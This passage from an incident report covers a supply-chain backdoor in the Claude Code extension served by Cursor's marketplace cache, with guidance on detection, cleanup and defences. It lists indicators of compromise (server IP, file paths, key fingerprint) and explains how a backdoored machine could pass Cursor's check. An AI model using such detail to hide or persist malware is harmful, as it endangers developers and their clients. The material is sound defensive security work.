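The two percentages have different bases, users and customers, so the second can't be read as a fifth of the first. A user is presumably one person, but a customer could be one person with a subscription or a company with thousands of developers. Cursor doesn't define "customer".

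The first limit is fewer than 500 people per million users. Contrary Research's figure of more than 1 million users doesn't give a firm total for the people affected, because it is almost a year old and covers only daily users. If 3 million people had used Cursor at least occasionally, for instance, the limit would be 1,500. Cursor's wording is also unclear about whether the limit is a share of all users or only of those who had Privacy Mode off. In the second case, the total affected would be smaller.

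The second limit, 0.01%, is even harder to convert to a number, because Cursor's customer count is uncertain. Contrary Research counted 50,000 businesses using Cursor in December 2025, which would make the limit five. The newsletter article *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* reports 360,000 paying customers in early 2025, which would make it 36. But Cursor's annual revenue rate has since grown from $100 million to $2 billion, and the article notes that the company hadn't updated its customer count. If customers had grown as fast as revenue, there would be about 7.2 million of them, and the limit would be 720. That is probably too high, because Cursor has also sold more expensive plans.

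Neither limit covers everyone affected. The second is for API credentials, and Cursor gives it when describing the agent traces, so it may not include passwords or the credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor has not published a number for either of those, or for the people whose emails, contact details or conversation summaries the attacker accessed.

An exposed session could also put people other than its user at risk. A developer might have pasted in a database password shared by a whole team, or a key belonging to a client. Cursor says that anyone who wasn't notified had no data in the traces. This may be true of users' own sessions, but a client whose key appeared in a contractor's session might not use Cursor, and would have to rely on a warning from the contractor or the service that issued the key.

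The groups can't be added together, because some people may belong to more than one. Cursor has not given a total. It says only that the vast majority of customers were not affected and that it contacted everyone who was.

### What Cursor says was not affected

Cursor's November update contains a long list of things that the attack didn't affect. Outsiders can check some of it, at least in part.

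| Not affected, according to Cursor | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The Cursor app, its official updates and the keys that sign them | Researchers can inspect the app and its signature, but can't see who had access to the keys |
| All other extensions in the marketplace | Anyone can compare a package from Cursor with the one on Open VSX, but needs a saved copy to check what Cursor served on October 29 |
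| Plugins from the separate Cursor Marketplace | Researchers can inspect the plugins for malicious code |
| Customers' code repositories | Customers can look for unusual activity in their own code host's access logs |
| Prompts and code of people using Privacy Mode | Nothing without Cursor's records |
| Production systems, and requests that users are sending to Cursor now | Nothing without Cursor's records |
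| Cloud Agents for customer teams, Grok Bot and other SpaceX SI products | Very little without the companies' records |

A few of these assurances are narrower than they may seem. The statement about repositories means that the attacker didn't get into the places where customers keep their code. Customers' code may still have been exposed, because an agent trace can include any code the agent read during the session.

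Privacy Mode kept people's coding sessions out of the stolen traces, but it didn't cover their emails to Cursor's support team or stop their editor from downloading the malicious extension. Someone who had used Privacy Mode from the first day could still have been affected in either way.

Cursor also says that the attack did not affect "the production systems and infrastructure that run Cursor". Cursor evidently means the systems behind the editor and its agent, and the claim is plausible for those. But most people would also call the marketplace cache a production system, because it was serving files to thousands of editors when the attacker changed it.

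There is better evidence about the other places that distribute Claude Code. Bot Mutiny cites a BleepingComputer report that early accounts also implicated npm, Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace, but that Cursor's marketplace turned out to be the only source. Rojas reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team then confirmed that nobody had published or distributed the malicious packages through Microsoft's marketplace, and that the Claude Code package on npm was unaffected.

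Microsoft runs that marketplace and owns npm through its subsidiary GitHub, so it could check the records of both without relying on Cursor. It also said that nobody had compromised Anthropic's systems, but it was only repeating Anthropic's assurance.

### Logins and misuse of stolen credentials

In its November update, Cursor doesn't say whether anyone logged in through the backdoor. Rojas writes that the flaw in the malware "appears to have limited real-world damage". This is a reasonable inference from how the code worked, but Rojas doesn't cite any examination of the affected computers.

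The lack of any report of logins from Cursor is weak evidence that none took place, because a login would have gone straight from the attacker's server to the developer's computer without touching Cursor's systems. The computer's SSH logs might show a login, if the owner checked before the system deleted them. Companies that found one might have reported it privately to Cursor, or told nobody.

The attacker certainly misused stolen credentials, by contrast, since Cursor says that was how they got into its internal tools and the marketplace cache. A percentage as small as 0.01% therefore isn't very reassuring, because a few working credentials can be enough for a serious break-in.

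Cursor was the target in those cases. Its update doesn't report that the attacker used customers' credentials against the customers themselves. Cursor might not know, because charges for running AI models with a stolen key would appear on the key owner's bill, and evidence that a key was used to open a company's database would be in that company's logs. Greig's account of the Fireworks breaches describes the theft of customers' secrets there, but doesn't connect it to any later misuse of Cursor users' credentials.

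## Checking and cleaning an affected computer

Anyone who installed or updated the Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace during those 11 hours on October 29 needed to check their computer. People whose credentials the attacker had found in Cursor's stored data needed to replace those credentials, even if they had never used the extension.

### Who needed to act

Cursor's instructions are for people who installed or updated to version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 on macOS or Windows. Many of them wouldn't remember doing so, because the editor updates extensions automatically. Owen (2026), in *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means*, suggests an easier question, which is whether Cursor was running with that extension during the window. Anyone unsure could run the check, which takes a few seconds.

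People with exposed credentials had to replace them. Cursor emailed team administrators a list of keys, but an administrator often isn't the person who uses a key, so administrators first had to find each key's owner. The owner then had to create a new key, switch their programs over to it and revoke the old one, because an old key usually keeps working until someone revokes it.

Revoking a key doesn't undo anything a thief has already done with it, so its owner should also check the bills and access logs of the service that issued it. Cursor doesn't say when the theft happened, so it's sensible to start from early October, when Fireworks found the first intrusion.

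### The check for the attacker's key

Cursor's check searches the user's `authorized_keys` file for the label `svc-telemetry`. On a Mac, the important part of the command is `grep -qs svc-telemetry ~/.ssh/authorized_keys`. `grep` searches a file for text, and `-qs` stops it from printing matching lines or an error if the file is missing. The command then prints either "svc-telemetry key found" or "No key found; machine not impacted". The Windows version also searches the key file that administrators share.

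If the check finds the key, the malicious code almost certainly ran on that computer. It probably also installed its startup files, opened the tunnel and sent the beacon. The result doesn't show whether the attacker ever logged in.

Hall advises checking the key's fingerprint as well as its label. Anyone who can edit the file can change the label without affecting the key. An attacker who had logged in could have changed the label to "backup" and kept their access, and Cursor's check would have found nothing. The fingerprint is a hash of the key itself, so changing the label doesn't alter it.

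The command `ssh-keygen -lf ~/.ssh/authorized_keys` lists the fingerprint of every key in the file. The attacker's key has the fingerprint `SHA256:0Z6R+DF64Do2nwQic8a7kkfDLNNk4IiK+2U2Rci4htk`. Any other key that the owner doesn't recognise is also worth investigating, because an intruder could have added it.

The fingerprint can also reveal a false alarm, since a company might already use `svc-telemetry` as the label for one of its own keys. The malware looked for that label first and wouldn't have added the attacker's key to a file that already contained it, but it could still have done everything else.

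### When "not impacted" is wrong

Searching one file for one label can't show that a computer was unaffected, because an infected computer could pass the check in several ways. The result is still probably right for most people, since the malware could add its key on almost any computer.

The malware may have failed to write the key. Some companies, for example, lock the `authorized_keys` file so that only their management software can change it. OpenSourceMalware found that the code ignores nearly all errors, so it would still have installed the startup files and sent the beacon.

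Something may also have removed the key before the user ran the check. Management software that regularly rewrites the file from a central list would delete the attacker's key but not change the startup files. A developer might have noticed an unfamiliar line and deleted it, or an attacker who had logged in could have deleted it after setting up another way in.

On October 30, some editors may still have needed a restart to load the tampered copy. Their users would have seen a reassuring message and then run the malware by restarting Cursor.

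Finally, the command searches the home folder of whoever runs it. If someone from IT logs in to a developer's Mac with their own account, they'll be checking their own keys instead of the developer's. The command prints "not impacted" even if they have no `authorized_keys` file.

Anyone who had an affected version during the window should therefore look for the malware's other traces, even after a negative result. A company can also search its network records. Focused Hunts recommends looking for outgoing connections from developers' computers on ports 22 and 8099, and for web requests to the path `/beacon`. Malware on a laptop can't easily delete records kept elsewhere, but those records may not cover the time a laptop spent on home Wi-Fi.

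### The main indicators of compromise

These come from Cursor's revised notice. `~` and `%USERPROFILE%` both stand for the user's home folder.

| Trace | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Extension folder, with 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 in its name | Ends in `darwin-arm64` | Ends in `win32-x64` |
| Attacker's SSH key | `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` | `%USERPROFILE%\.ssh\authorized_keys` |
| Tunnel script and its key | `~/.config/.smt` and `.smtk` | `%USERPROFILE%\.config\smt.cmd` and `smtk` |
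| Startup entry | `~/Library/LaunchAgents/com.apple.sysmond.plist` | Scheduled task `SysMon`, or `sysmon.cmd` in the Startup folder |
| Running tunnel | `ssh` or `autossh` with `*:0:localhost:22` in its command | `ssh` with `*:0:localhost:22` in its command |
| Attacker's server | `134.209.82.225`, ports 22 and 8099 | The same |

An extension folder with one of these names may still be genuine. In a tampered copy, the file `extension.js` contains both the server's address and the text `svc-telemetry`.

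A Mac's file browser normally hides files whose names begin with a dot, so it's easier to look for the tunnel files in the terminal. On Windows, the name `SysMon` can be confused with Microsoft's genuine Sysmon tool, which runs as a service. A company may have installed that tool on purpose, so its presence doesn't mean that the computer is infected.

### Isolating the computer and saving evidence

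Cursor tells users to isolate a computer that shows signs of the backdoor. An individual can do this by switching off Wi-Fi and unplugging any network cable. A company can often use its security software to block all connections except the software's own. Isolation closes the tunnel and stops an intruder from using the computer to reach others on the same network. The attacker's server was already offline when Cursor gave this advice, so the main reason to isolate a computer was that an intruder might have installed something else. Users need to download the repair script before they disconnect, or copy it from another computer afterwards.

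The script will delete much of the evidence, but Cursor doesn't tell users to save it first. CodeReport Global's *Claude Code 2.1.313 Backdoor* (2026), an anonymous guide, advises companies to copy the extension, the SSH files and the startup entries before running the script. This is also good advice for individuals who aren't sure whether the attacker logged in, because the dates on those files show when the malware ran.

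The computer's SSH logs are even more useful. According to Focused Hunts, they show which public key someone used to log in. An investigator should search them for the fingerprint of the attacker's key rather than for a foreign internet address, because a login through the tunnel would appear to come from the computer itself.

### Why uninstalling or updating was not enough

Uninstalling or updating the extension leaves the attacker's key, the tunnel script and the startup entry in place, because they are outside its folder. Uninstalling can also delete the tampered `extension.js`, which is the clearest evidence of what happened.

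Removing just one of the other parts isn't enough either. If a Mac user stops only the tunnel, the startup entry opens it again. Deleting only the startup file doesn't stop a script that is already running. If the user deletes the key but keeps the tampered extension, the malware puts the key back the next time the editor loads the extension.

### What Cursor's repair scripts do

Cursor published one script for each system. According to Cursor, the scripts remove the malicious extension, the startup files, any running tunnel and the attacker's key.

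Mac users should run the script from their own account, without administrator rights. The malware put its files in the affected user's home folder, and a script run as administrator might look in a different one. Windows users do need administrator rights, presumably because the malware may have created a task that runs as SYSTEM. On an office PC, a colleague from IT may have to enter their own password to start the script. It's worth repeating the check from the developer's account afterwards, in case the script looked in the colleague's folder.

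The scripts finish with a non-zero exit status if anything remains. Terminals don't normally display this number, so a Mac user has to type `echo $?` straight after the script ends to see it. On Windows, the user can type `$LASTEXITCODE` in the PowerShell window. A zero means the script found none of the things it looks for, but someone could still have logged in.

Cursor's description also doesn't mention switching off the SSH service. If the malware managed to turn it on, it may still be on after the repair, so anyone who doesn't use SSH should check the setting and turn it off.

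### Cleaning or rebuilding

Rebuilding a computer means erasing it and reinstalling the operating system. Cursor tells users to assess whether they need to do this but doesn't say how to decide. The decision depends mostly on whether the attacker could have logged in. The malware always installed the same few files, which a script can delete, but an attacker who logged in could have used the command line to install anything, and no published list would include it.

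If the SSH service was off for the whole time that the attacker's server was running, cleaning is enough. If the logs show a login with the attacker's key, the owner should rebuild. If the service was on and complete logs show no such login, cleaning is reasonable, although an intruder who gained administrator rights could have edited the logs. The choice is harder if the service was on but the logs are missing or don't go back far enough. Rebuilding is better in that case, because it takes about a day of work, and a hidden backdoor on a developer's computer could do a company far more harm.

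Hall is stricter and advises organisations to bring in an incident response team if they find that anyone used the extension. That makes sense for a company with many developers, which has to find out whether an intruder moved from one computer to another.

A full backup from the evening of October 29 may contain the attacker's key and the startup entry, and restoring it would put both back. After a rebuild, it's safer to restore only documents and code from the backup, then reinstall programs and set up SSH by hand.

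### Which credentials to replace

The beacon contained only the names of environment variables, but Cursor tells everyone with an infected computer to replace the credentials accessible from that computer, in case the attacker logged in later.

If a login was possible, the owner should follow that advice in full. The list includes the values of environment variables, passwords in configuration files, private SSH keys and access tokens for code hosts. The most urgent are those that let someone change a company's live systems or publish software to other people. The owner should also sign out of important websites on all devices, because someone who has copied a browser's login session doesn't need the password, and changing the password doesn't always end the session.

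If a login was impossible, the evidence justifies replacing far fewer credentials. It makes sense to replace those whose names were in the beacon, mainly as a precaution in case the owner is wrong about the SSH service. The attacker knows that these credentials exist and whose computer they are on, which would make them an obvious target. To see roughly what the attacker saw, the owner can type `env` in Cursor's terminal on a Mac and look for names containing KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, PASS, AWS or GCP.

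Cursor says to replace passwords and keys from a trusted computer. If the infected computer has a second backdoor, the attacker could read any new password the owner creates on it. The owner can revoke old keys immediately from another computer, but should wait until the infected one is clean before putting new keys on it.

### Example: a Mac with the key and Remote Login off

Suppose a developer runs Cursor's check on October 30 and finds the key. She looks in her Mac's sharing settings and sees that Remote Login is off. She has never turned it on, and she always opens Cursor by clicking its icon, which doesn't give it administrator rights.

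The attacker couldn't have logged in to her Mac through the tunnel, but she still needs to clean it.

The owner of an affected Mac can download the repair script, switch off Wi-Fi, copy the suspicious files to a USB stick and then run the script from their own account. They don't need to erase the Mac if `echo $?` prints 0 right after the script finishes, they recognise every fingerprint in `authorized_keys`, and after a restart there is no `com.apple.sysmond.plist` in their LaunchAgents folder and no tunnel running.

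Her environment variables include an Amazon key and a token for her code host. She replaces both from another computer and doesn't change her other passwords. The attacker probably has her name and work email address, which she can't replace, and knows that she uses Amazon's cloud. That is enough to write a convincing fake warning about her Amazon key, so for a while she should be wary of links in security emails and go to the provider's website herself.

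If she had turned on Remote Login for an hour that Thursday, she would have to search the SSH logs for the attacker's fingerprint before running the script. If the logs no longer covered that hour, she should erase the Mac and replace every credential on it.

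## What Cursor changed, and which defences would have stopped the attack

By November 13, Cursor had made changes to address almost every step of the attack. The main gap is at the last step, since Cursor's list of completed measures doesn't include any new check by the editor on the packages it installs.

| Link | Change Cursor reported | Defence that addresses it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
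| Supplier's key | Left Fireworks, deactivated the key, restricted where credentials work | Short-lived keys tied to a network location | Intruders working from inside a supplier's network |
| Stored traces | Ended Fireworks' access to all shared data | Sharing less and deleting it sooner | No stated limit on how long Cursor keeps or shares traces |
| Secrets in the traces | Scans code and other internal data for secrets | Removing secrets before storage | Passwords that a filter doesn't recognise |
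| Internal tools | Replaced all credentials in use on internal systems | Location limits and a second login step | Credentials that leak in future |
| Write access to the cache | Rebuilt the marketplace, checked all other extensions | Repeated comparison with Open VSX | Tampering after that check |
| Installation in the editor | None listed | Signature checks, delayed updates, allowlists | Any tampered package that gets into the cache |

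### The supplier's key

Cursor moved all its inference traffic off Fireworks and cut off Fireworks' access to every data set Cursor had shared with it. Cursor also expanded network restrictions across its service providers, so that a stolen credential won't work outside its intended location.

The owner of a storage bucket can list the internet addresses from which it accepts requests. Requests from any other address fail, even with the right key. If Cursor had limited its bucket to Fireworks' training machines, a thief who copied the key could not have opened the bucket from their own computer.

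With short-lived keys, the supplier's program proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives a key that works for perhaps an hour, then requests another. A thief who finds last week's key in a settings file can't use it. Cursor doesn't say whether the key it gave Fireworks had an expiry date.

Both defences are much weaker against an intruder inside the supplier's systems. On October 24, someone ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines. An attacker on such a machine may be able to send requests from an approved address and obtain new keys for as long as they have access. So if Cursor's key leaked in that intrusion, the defences might only have slowed the attacker. They would probably have worked well if it leaked in the early October theft of stored credentials.

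Address lists also need upkeep, because suppliers add and move machines, and each change can break access until somebody updates the list. Some services don't offer address limits, which is probably why Cursor says it applied them "where possible".

Two days after Cursor's update, David recommended narrow permissions and network limits for every key a company gives a supplier, and advised companies to practise cutting a supplier off quickly. This is good advice, but a quick cutoff only helps once the company knows there is a problem. Uber cut its connections to Fireworks on the day of the warning, two days after the attacker had read the licence data.

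### Secrets in stored traces

Cursor added secret scanning to all its code repositories and expanded it to "other internal data sources". Cursor doesn't say whether those sources include agent traces and support messages, the two places where the attacker found users' credentials.

Keys with a fixed prefix are the easiest to find, so Open VSX added one to its publishing tokens in 2025, according to the Eclipse Foundation. For other keys, a scanner can look for long, random-looking strings, but many harmless identifiers look the same. A strict filter would remove those too, making the traces less useful for training, while a lenient one would leave some keys behind. Either could miss a password such as "bluebird7". An AI model could recognise it from the sentence around it, but running a model over every trace costs money, and the model will still miss some secrets.

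If the filter removes secrets only from the copies Cursor shares, an intruder who reaches the originals can still get all the secrets. Filtering before storage is safer, but nobody can then restore text that the filter removed by mistake. If a scan of old data finds a working key, someone has to revoke it, because deleting it from the archive doesn't affect copies that already exist.

The other option is to have less data to steal. David advises sending suppliers the minimum. Most of Cursor's leaked traces dated from 2025, so some had probably been in the bucket for months. Cursor could have removed each batch once Fireworks had finished with it, but would then have had to upload it again to train another model on the same sessions.

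### Internal tools and the cache credential

Cursor first replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had exposed, then all the others in use across its internal systems. This only deals with past leaks, because an employee could still paste one of the new credentials into an agent session.

The network restrictions should last longer, because they make a leaked password useful only from an approved location. A second login step, such as a physical security key, also stops someone who has only a password. But it generally doesn't protect the API keys that programs use, because nobody is there to approve the login.

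In normal operation, only the program that copies packages from Open VSX has to write to the marketplace cache. If that program received a temporary credential for each job, there would be no permanent one for an employee to leave in a document or a message. An attacker would have to break into the program's own server. However, staff would find it harder to make an urgent change by hand, such as removing a malicious package. Cursor says it reviewed and rebuilt the marketplace, but it doesn't say who or what can write to the new one.

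### Comparing cached packages with Open VSX

If Cursor had regularly compared its cached packages with the originals, the attacker couldn't have kept the tampered ones in the cache for 11 hours, even with write access.

*node-ovsx-sign*, a software package for signing Open VSX extensions and checking the signatures, already produces a list of every file in an extension with its size and hash. In the tampered Claude Code packages, `extension.js` would not have matched its entry. If Cursor had checked its packages against these lists every ten minutes and removed any that failed, it would have cut the exposure from 11 hours to about ten minutes. A check before every download could have prevented the exposure entirely, but would take more computing power, especially for a large package like Claude Code.

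The checking program has to get its list of expected hashes directly from Open VSX and run somewhere the cache credential doesn't give access to. Otherwise the attacker could change those hashes as well.

If Open VSX is offline or has withdrawn a version, Cursor has nothing to compare its copy with unless it saved the list earlier. The check also passes if a malicious package is on Open VSX itself, because the two copies match.

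Other companies also have reason to run such a check. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX and software sovereignty in the era of AI-driven developer tools* lists the option to mirror or self-host Open VSX among the advantages for companies that make developer tools, and every such copy carries the same risk as Cursor's cache.

### Signatures that the editor checks

A signature check in the editor could have protected users even while the attacker controlled what Cursor's marketplace sent them. The editor would need a public key from somewhere other than the cache. Cursor could build it into the app, which the attacker never reached.

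*node-ovsx-sign* signs packages with a private key held on the server, so the signature is the registry's. It shows that the package hasn't changed since Open VSX signed it, and checking it would have been enough to stop the attack on October 29.

A signature from Anthropic would give more protection, because it would also reveal tampering at Open VSX. Some publishers already sign their own extensions. Rocket Software's *amc vscode extension signing* tells users to compare the 40-character fingerprint of the company's public key with the one in the instructions before importing the key. Hardly anyone will do this for every extension, and automatic updates give users no chance to do it. The editor would have to check signatures itself, for example by storing each publisher's key and rejecting updates signed with a different one. Publishers would then have another key to protect, and they would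 need a way to replace it if they lost it, which an attacker might abuse.

Forks of VS Code have had trouble with signatures partly because Microsoft and Open VSX use different formats. In a discussion opened by sourishkrout (2025) about another project based on VS Code, a project member wrote that they were never clear on how Open VSX's signatures worked and suggested turning off the signature check in the next release.

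A signature check is also of little use if people get used to ignoring it. A Linux user in *Vscode oss can't verify extensions* tried to install a Python extension in the open-source version of VS Code, which couldn't verify the signature and offered an "Install Anyway" button. Someone who has clicked that button for a harmless extension will probably click it for a malicious one. Removing the button would be safer, but then users couldn't install genuine extensions with faulty signatures, as happened to Cursor users who wanted Jupyter.

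A mandatory check of Open VSX's signature looks like the most worthwhile of these defences for Cursor. It would have stopped this attack however the attacker got into the cache, and it wouldn't require thousands of publishers to do anything.

### A delay before automatic updates

A code editor could wait a day or two before installing a new version of an extension. The tampered copies were available for only about 11 hours, so a delay could have protected people who received them through automatic updates. During the delay, security companies would examine the release, and users who installed it sooner might notice a problem.

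The delay has to run from the moment the file last changed. If the editor used the release date in the marketplace's listing instead, an attacker could replace the package of a version that Anthropic had published three days earlier, and the editor would treat the replacement as old enough to trust. This weakness matters here because the attacker replaced stored packages without having to publish a new release.

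Delayed updates also delay security fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, while users waiting for the update are still vulnerable. On October 29, a delay would have kept Anthropic's clean version from anyone who had already installed a tampered copy by hand. The marketplace could exempt urgent fixes from the delay, but an attacker who controls a release could mark it as urgent.

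A day seems a reasonable compromise for most extensions. A week would be too long for a coding agent that is updated often and reads text from the internet, because a flaw in it can be serious.

Users can get a similar effect by turning off automatic updates and updating by hand every few days, though they tend to forget.

### Company allowlists

An allowlist names the extensions that a company's developers may install. VS Code has had a setting for this since late 2024. It is a good defence against obscure extensions that nobody at the company has looked at, but a list of names would not have helped a company that had approved Claude Code, because the tampered copy had the same name and publisher.

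A list of approved versions is stricter. A company that allowed only an older release would have avoided both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. But if it had tested a genuine copy of 2.1.313 and approved that version number, the editor could still have accepted the attacker's package, which had the same number.

A company can solve this by approving the package's hash, or by keeping its own store of tested packages and blocking Cursor's marketplace. Either would have stopped the attack at that company if it had tested a genuine copy. Both take staff time for every release. If testing takes too long, developers will be stuck with old versions and some will bypass the rule.

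### GlassWorm and leaked publishing tokens

Most known attacks on editor extensions start at the registry. In the GlassWorm campaign of October 2025, the attackers used other people's publishing tokens to publish malicious extensions on Open VSX. A token lets a program upload new versions in a developer's name. Some developers had accidentally left theirs in public code repositories, where the security company Wiz found them. The malware stole credentials from more developers, which could help the attackers get into more accounts.

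Koi Security, which described the campaign, called it a self-propagating worm. The Eclipse Foundation disagreed, because the malware didn't spread between computers without the attackers' help. It also thought the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of victims, since bots and the attackers' promotional tricks had inflated the count. The foundation had an obvious interest in a smaller number, but downloads are a poor measure of victims.

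The foundation revoked the affected tokens and considered the incident closed by October 21, 2025. It also announced shorter default lifetimes for tokens. The remedy for Cursor's supplier key was similar, since a leaked key does less harm if it soon stops working.

### Unclaimed names

Koi needed no stolen credential for its experiment with recommended extensions that were missing from Open VSX, because their names were unclaimed. The editor recommended some extensions when a user opened a certain type of file, and others when it found a certain program on the computer. Koi's placeholder extension for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, was installed at least 500 times, according to Briefly's *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk in Open VSX*.

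Cursor fixed the recommendations, but the same confusion over names can arise when someone moves from VS Code. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a user of Cursor's forum reports that Cursor transferred their old extensions and, for one of them, installed a malicious package from Open VSX, where a stranger had claimed the name. The user examined the code and found that it sent data to an outside website. This is one person's report, but the problem is plausible because the same name can have different owners in VS Code's marketplace and Open VSX.

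Koi also found a flaw in Open VSX's automated publishing system that could have let someone upload extensions without authorisation, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory*. Koi reported it on May 4, 2025, and the foundation had fully fixed it by June 24. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution.

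The defences work very differently depending on where the attacker gets in:

| Defence | Cursor's cache, October 2026 | GlassWorm | Unclaimed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning at publication on Open VSX | No help | Could catch it | Could catch it |
| Comparing the cache with Open VSX | Would catch it | No help | No help |
| Open VSX's signature, checked by the editor | Would stop it | No help | No help |
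| Publisher's signature, checked by the editor | Would stop it | Would stop it, unless the signing key leaked too | No help if the impostor is the first publisher the editor sees |
| Delay before automatic updates | Helps if the delay runs from the file's last change | Helps if someone finds the malware in time | No help with a first installation |
| Company allowlist of names | Helps only if Claude Code isn't on it | Helps only if the extension isn't on it | Helps only if the name isn't on it |

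GlassWorm would have passed the two checks that look most effective against the October 2026 attack. Its malicious packages were on Open VSX itself, so Cursor's copies would have matched them and the registry's signature would have been valid. Cursor therefore needs Open VSX to scan its packages well, even though scanning could not have prevented the October attack.

### Why scanning at Open VSX could not have caught the tampered copies

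In October 2025, the Eclipse Foundation announced scanning of extensions at publication, but the scanning took longer to arrive than the announcement suggested. In January 2026, the Foundation wrote that the registry had until then relied mainly on investigating extensions after somebody reported them. It planned to monitor new uploads from February without blocking any, then move towards enforcement in March. Under the new system, the registry would hold suspicious uploads for review before publishing them.

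Malicious extensions still got onto Open VSX after March. In June, Pluto Security (2026) described a campaign of copycat extensions, some with names related to Claude, Gemini and Cursor. Pluto linked 43 versions directly to the malicious code. Another 15 were still available and fitted the pattern, but didn't contain that code when it checked. Mascellino (2026), in *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*, reported 77 counterfeit extensions that contacted a single domain. Nineteen of them collected identifying details from Git and from the systems that automatically build and test a team's code.

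Open VSX also blocks the names of known malicious extensions, which can prevent the publishers they imitated from using those names. Gooding (2026) reports in *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* that the registry unblocked three such names in August as the genuine publishers moved to claim them.

These cases suggest that the scanning was either late or easy to evade. But even a perfect scanner at Open VSX would not have helped on October 29, because the attacker changed the copy on Cursor's server and nobody sent the changed file back to be scanned.

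Scanning the packages in Cursor's own cache might have stopped the attack. The tampered `extension.js` contained the IP address of the attacker's server and tried to add a key to `authorized_keys`, which an editor extension rarely has reason to do. The forum user who received the malicious package assumed that Cursor already scanned extensions. If Cursor scans them only when they arrive from Open VSX, an attacker who writes directly to the cache avoids that scan too.
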